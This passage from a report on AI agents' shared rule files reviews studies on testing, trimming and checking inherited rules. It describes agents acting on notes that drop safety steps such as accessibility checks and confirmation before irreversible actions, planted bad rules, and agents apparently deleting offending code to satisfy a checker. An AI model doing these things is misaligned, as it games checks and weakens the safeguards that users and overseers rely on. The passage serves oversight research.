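The document did not lead agents to test the whole program more often. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work. A written priority can influence many agents, but it works best when one of them is assigned to act on it.

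The document alone was less reliable than its average suggests. Its effect varied between models, and it helped inconsistently when the agents built a news recommendation system. Combining it with a safety lead was the most dependable arrangement on both tasks. The study tested only Claude models and used each document for only one project, so it doesn't show whether a safety rule would keep working after months in an inherited file.

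This suggests that shared memory doesn't necessarily make agents worse. The safety document and the notes about speed both rely on agents acting on text that another agent wrote. The difference is that the researchers had stated the safety goal and told the manager to write it down.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

| Part of the claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Notes favour an outcome more than anyone asked | Shown in simulated sessions with ordinary requests |
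| Later agents act on those notes | Shown repeatedly in simulations, by comparison with agents that had no notes |
| Their actions lead to more notes of the same kind | Suggested by one simulated run in which customers rewarded refunds |
| The tendency lasts and spreads to other tasks | Shown for reduced caution, but not for a particular aim |
| Nobody chose the outcome | Shown for reduced caution after harmless tasks; most evidence of inherited aims involves pressure or planting |
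| All of this happens in a system people really use | Not shown |

The evidence for the individual parts makes the claim plausible, but it comes from different experiments with different kinds of memory. The evidence for reinforcement is the weakest, because nobody has followed a shared file for long enough to see whether notes that favour an outcome lead agents to write more such notes. Even without reinforcement, a single bad note can do a lot of harm. If fifty of the ferry company's sessions load "skip the accessibility checks", all fifty may skip them, even if none adds another note.

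## How can agents and people tell which rules to keep?

A bad rule can affect every session that loads it until someone finds and removes it. Recorded reasons and citations to the code help identify bad rules, but a rule can have a good reason and an accurate citation and still make agents' work worse. The most direct test is to run agents with and without the rule, which takes more runs than most people would expect.

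### Why an agent's opinion of a rule is weak evidence

ACE's Reflector labels playbook entries as helpful or harmful. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (October 2026) compared those labels with measured effects. It grouped the lessons in ACE playbooks into blocks by topic and measured how much each block changed agents' success. Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between labels and effects was only 0.21. A value of 1 would mean that the labels ranked the blocks in the same order as the measured effects, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

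One rule told AppWorld agents to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" when finishing a task. This careful-sounding rule is wrong for the many AppWorld tasks that expect no answer. With this rule and similar ones in the prompt, the model Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without the rules. These rules lowered its success rate by an estimated 31.8 points. The Reflector had labelled the quoted rule helpful 123 times and never harmful.

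Every AppWorld task ends with the same command, so the rule was in use whenever an agent succeeded. The Reflector had a record of a successful attempt that followed a sensible rule, but nothing to show how the attempt would have gone without it. When its feedback included which tests had failed, the Reflector didn't write rules of this kind.

Failures can mislead an agent too. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted three bad rules in a small model's playbook, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 53.3%. The model ignored one of the rules, so no failures could reveal that it was bad. The researchers could attribute 51 of the 84 wrong answers to the planted rules. An agent that chose one failure at random to learn from would have chosen one with another cause about 40% of the time.

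### When two rules cover the same need

Invented success rates for the ferry company's two overlapping rules, to run the booking tests one at a time and to use a command that already does so, show how a test can mislead:

| Rules in the file | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| Only "one at a time" | 70% |
| Only the command | 70% |
| Both | 70% |

Each of the two rules looks useless when only that rule is removed, but deleting both loses ten points. Testing again after the first deletion would prevent this mistake by showing that the remaining rule matters, but every new test needs new runs.

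*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how much this kind of overlap can hide. Leaving out a memory record raised the rate of wrong answers by 59 points when that record was the only evidence for the answer, but by 5 points when the agent could find the same fact elsewhere.

A rule's value can also depend on which other rules are kept with it, so measuring it once is not enough. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the most useful skill in a collection contributed much less after the researchers removed a related one.

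### How many runs a test needs

Suppose agents succeed in 60% of tasks without a rule and 65% with it. Statisticians usually want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs needed in each group is then:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)²
  ≈ 1,470
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The middle term measures how much results vary from run to run. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

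Testing this one rule would take about 2,940 runs in total. Detecting an improvement of one point, from 60% to 61%, would take about 75,000. This makes rules that seldom apply very hard to test. If the rule about loading the winter timetable matters in one task out of a hundred, it can't raise overall success by more than one point, even if it prevents a failure every time.

Many rules rarely apply. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports that about half of the instructions the researchers could turn into checks never applied to any commit in their data. It makes more sense to test a rare rule on tasks where it applies, for instance by replaying the failure that prompted it.

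### Testing many rules in the same runs

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* reduces the cost by testing everything at once. Its method works like this:

1. ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet writes three playbooks from the same training tasks, taken in different orders.
2. Software divides each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons, using embeddings.
3. For every attempt at a practice task, the software tosses a virtual coin for each block to decide whether it goes into the prompt.
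4. The software estimates each block's effect as the average success with the block minus the average success without it, after adjusting for how hard each task is.
5. It keeps the blocks with positive effects, best first, up to 40% of the playbook's original length.
6. It compares the three trimmed playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook on new practice attempts, and gives later agents whichever did best.

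The coin tosses are independent, so attempts with a given block contain about the same mix of other blocks as attempts without it. The difference in average score between the two groups is therefore the block's effect averaged over every combination of the others. In the ferry example, each rule is worth ten points when the other is absent and nothing when it is present, so each gets an estimate of five points and the method keeps both. Keeping a duplicate takes up a little space, which is much better than losing both rules. In practice, the software might well put two such similar rules in the same block, which would then get an estimate of the full ten points.

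Every run also supplies evidence about every block. For a five-point effect and eight blocks, the figures are:

| How the eight blocks are tested | Total runs |
|---|---|
| A separate experiment for each | 23,520 |
| One group without each block, and one shared comparison group | 13,230 |
| All eight randomised at once | 2,940 |

The last method needs 4.5 times fewer runs than the one above it, and the saving grows with the number of blocks tested. For *m* blocks, the number of runs falls by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2, so testing 39 rules separately would take 20 times fewer runs. One drawback is that more comparisons produce more false alarms. If none of eight blocks had any effect, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one would appear to have an effect at the 5% significance level.

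The study used only 600 to 684 practice attempts per playbook. By the formula above, that is too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 11 points, though the threshold is somewhat lower because the method compares attempts at the same task. The method therefore keeps any block with a positive estimate, without requiring a significance test, and relies on the final comparison to catch mistakes.

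### How much playbooks differ, and what testing them gains

The effect of a playbook on scores varied widely between growth runs. On AppWorld, with detailed test feedback, Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with three different ACE playbooks, and 78.4 with no playbook. The runs that produced the playbooks differed only in the order of the training tasks and the randomness of the model's output. Across the 11 ACE settings, the first playbook helped in five, made little difference in two, and lowered the score by more than five points in four.

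The study then averaged the results over those 11 settings and eight more with Dynamic Cheatsheet:

| What later agents received | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| A whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own labels or usage counts | 53.8 |
| One playbook, trimmed by the randomised test | 61.6 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.4 |
| The full method | 66.9 |

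The full method scored 11.4 points higher than the whole playbook. Trimming contributed only half a point of that gain, and the rest came from growing three playbooks and choosing the best, with the option of using none. Trimming helped more when playbooks grew long. In nine settings where ACE could go through the training tasks up to ten times, the full method averaged 3.1 points more than choosing among whole playbooks.

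A team that has spent a year building one rule file can't easily develop two alternatives, so the more relevant figure for them is the rise from 55.5 to 61.6, which came from trimming a single playbook.

For ACE, the full method used an average of 1.16 billion tokens before the playbook was used, compared with 227 million for growing one playbook. Later tasks needed 138,000 tokens each instead of 212,000. At that rate, shorter prompts alone would offset the extra tokens after about 12,600 tasks. The method also needs practice tasks that can be scored reliably. When a language model judged success on AppWorld instead, the trimmed playbooks failed for both Qwen models.

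### Accepting only revisions that improve the score

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, describe a cheaper safeguard called RSEA. An agent attempts some training tasks, and a model uses the results to rewrite its strategy, skills and playbook. The software scores the new version on *held-out* tasks, which the model did not see while rewriting:

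```
if score(new) ≥ score(current):   current = new
if score(new) > score(best):      best = new
```

The saved "best" version starts empty. If no revision beats it, later agents get no extra text. A revision that only ties with the saved version can be the starting point for the next rewrite, but it is never given to later agents.

According to the paper, a process with this rule "cannot do worse than not evolving at all". This holds for the recorded scores on the held-out tasks, but not for later tasks, because a harmful revision can score well by luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, a revision lowers this to 55%, and there are 20 held-out tasks. If the results are independent, the worse version still scores higher about 32% of the time. If the agent tries five such revisions, at least one outscores the original about 65% of the time.

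RSEA's tests on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, used a pool of 30 development tasks for both rewriting and held-out scoring, so luck could easily have affected the results. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* describes a real case in which a system accepted a new skill because the overall score rose by only 0.006. In a later test, the skill's own effect was −0.005, but even 314 paired questions could measure such an effect only to within about 0.04.

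RSEA raised success on ALFWorld from 64.6% to 69.3%, a statistically significant gain. On the GAIA and τ-bench benchmarks, the agent solved one task fewer with RSEA than without it. On WebShop, RSEA rejected every revision, so both agents had the same instructions, yet they scored 0.437 and 0.429. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't guarantee safety on later tasks when the held-out set is small.

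Removing the held-out test from the full version lowered its ALFWorld score only slightly, from 67.3% to 66.7%. The test matters more when added text hurts performance. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no such test, scored 0.136 on WebShop.

Tasks can also change after the test. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* used RSEA's rule to choose among whole playbooks, and the chosen playbook sometimes scored worse than no playbook, by up to 5.4 points with ACE and 7.1 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The randomised method made the same choice in the 7.1-point case. The practice tasks used for choosing came from a different part of AppWorld than the final tests. When the researchers instead chose playbooks using half of the final tasks and scored them on the other half, most of the shortfall disappeared. The ferry company would need to refresh its held-out tasks as the work changes, while keeping a few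 from each season.

A stricter test would reject revisions that improve results only slightly. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a system that retests revisions and requires them to improve results by a minimum margin. If a revision falls short, the system can remove a suspect rule and test the remaining changes once more. It did this three times and kept the trimmed revision once.

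### Confirming, forgetting, separating and training

Some systems judge rules by the agent's ordinary work instead of running a separate experiment. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns a pattern into a rule once it has held in at least three review periods, and drops the rule if fewer than 40% of its last ten uses succeeded. The rule about sailings after midnight, which has 40 past successes, would be dropped after seven failures in a row instead of 44.

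Ten uses is a small sample, however, and a rule with a true success rate of 60% has about a 5% chance of falling below the limit in any given ten. The success rate also doesn't measure how often agents would have succeeded without the rule. AEL could therefore delete a rule that raises success on some very hard tasks from 30% to 38%.

*Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes RSPM, a method that discards much more. After every ten tasks, or when failures suddenly increase, RSPM groups recent failures, writes one short rule for each group and deletes the original records. Rules lose weight over time unless new cases support them. In one long conversation where the agent was already often wrong, RSPM deleted 43% of its memory and scored 19.5 points below the baseline. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that any memory involved in a failure caused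 it. Once the records are deleted, a later agent also cannot correct a poor summary.

RIZZ, the system that Goel and colleagues compared with ACE, keeps a separate memory for each family of tasks and saves only work that an automatic scorer has approved. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, the approved content helped more than the separation did. Hiding the approved memories from the model lowered the score from 0.505 to 0.439, while putting everything in one memory lowered it to 0.485. On a set of programming questions, RIZZ created about 40 memories, most with fewer than ten examples, and did worse than an agent with no memory.

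In Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, the decision itself is the subject of training. A small model learns when to add, revise or delete skills, and gets its reward after another agent has used them on related tasks:

```
reward = success on later tasks + share of valid edits
         + 0.1 × quality, as judged by a model + 0.05 × brevity
```

On ALFWorld, an agent succeeded 53.1% of the time with skills from the untrained model and 61.2% with skills from the trained one. With skills from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model without this training, it succeeded 50.7% of the time. Training for ALFWorld took about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors, so few teams would do it for a single rule file.

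| System | Test | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEL | Routing generated support tickets | 51.2% (no memory) | 84.0% |
| RSPM | Simulated software issues | 40.0% (ordinary memory) | 49.1% |
| RIZZ | TRACE, a mix of task families | 0.637 (no memory) | 0.706 |
| SkillOS | ALFWorld, with Qwen3-8B | 47.9% (no memory) | 61.2% |

Except for SkillOS's, these results are weak evidence of how well each system chooses rules, because they measure the whole system. AEL also learns how to search its memory, for example, and Xu and colleagues did not test its promotion rule separately. RSPM's result comes from a simulation of the SWE-bench software issues, not from agents fixing them.

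### When a rule should become a check

Programs can enforce some rules, so those rules don't need to stay in the prompt as advice. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to turn rule files into programs that block forbidden commands, search code for forbidden patterns and check how parts of the code depend on one another. When an agent breaks a rule, it gets an error with the rule's text and can then correct its work.

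Sharma tested the checks on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using rule files that a model had written from the projects' documentation. The share of finished changes that broke none of the rules rose from 67.0% with the rule file alone to 88.3% with the checks, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. Feedback from a language model that reviewed the changes against the file did not help. Compliance was 50.3%, and 52.3% of bugs were fixed.

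The compliance figures make the checks look more effective than they are, because Sharma scored every group with the same programs that had given one group its feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a sample of 384 violations that the programs reported in existing code, so roughly one report in six was wrong. The system also applies ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing packages), it blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder.

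A rule is worth turning into an automated check when a program can detect violations, exceptions are rare and a mistake would have serious consequences. The ferry company's rule about storing prices in whole cents meets all three conditions. A check can go out of date like any other rule, but a false alarm at least alerts someone to the problem.

Checks work best when the agent doesn't have to remember to run them. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted six numerical errors in each research paper that agents were revising. An average of 3.08 errors remained when there was no check, but none remained when a check automatically refused bad edits. Refusing edits at random left 2.71, so slowing the agents down wasn't enough on its own. The automatic check more than doubled the number of steps the agents took.

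The extra work also costs money. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), the cost per change rose from $0.06 to $0.17 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 with Claude Fable 5.1 when agents received a checker's findings about rule violations in pull requests. Part of the increase paid for a test of whether the agent had deleted code, presumably because deleting the offending lines is an easy way to satisfy a checker.

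### What human approval costs and catches

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many bad rule edits a human reviewer catches, or how long the reviewing takes. The time looks manageable on a rough estimate. If the ferry company's agents propose ten notes a day and each takes half a minute to read, approval takes about 20 hours over a working year. A bigger risk is that the reviewer stops reading carefully, since most developers in the MemoSync interviews rarely read their rule files in full.

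A person who reads the notes can catch errors that tests of task success would miss. The user whose agent turned a request for speed into a note against confirmation steps would have spotted the mistake immediately. But she would probably have approved AppWorld's rule about always giving an answer, because it sounds sensible. She would have needed the test results to learn that it did harm.

Approval is more useful before a note goes into memory than afterwards. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that save a user's claims and later rely on them when they shouldn't. For one of them, Hermes-Agent, later failures fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user withdrew the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user had the agent edit the saved memory. Strongly instructing the agent beforehand not to save the claim lowered failures from 35.3% to 29.3%,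 about as much as two turns of editing did.

ContextCov stores its checks in a file that developers can read and change before the checks take effect, so a person can approve a check once instead of watching every session. Teams could also require approval only for notes that grant a permission or set a priority, and let agents save facts about the code without it.

### Rules that raise success but shift priorities

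All of these selection methods score task success or something close to it, so any of them could accept the note about skipping the accessibility checks. If the tests check only whether the timetable came out on time, agents with the note will do better, a randomised experiment will show a positive effect, and RSEA will accept the note. Training would make the problem worse, because a curator like the one in SkillOS would learn to write more notes of that kind. In *SEABench*, the self-modified assistants completed more tasks than the unmodified ones but failed more safety tests.

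A randomised experiment can measure more than the success rate. For every attempt, the ferry company could also record whether the agent ran the accessibility checks and whether it asked before an irreversible action, then keep a rule only if success rises and neither measure falls. Measuring common behaviour this way takes almost no extra runs, but rare harms need far more data. Detecting an increase in the rate of a harm from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 runs in each group.

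The memory trap experiments suggest that permanent notes could be tested in fewer runs by trying them on tasks designed to be dangerous. A handful of runs would have revealed the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but someone has to think of the right dangerous task first.
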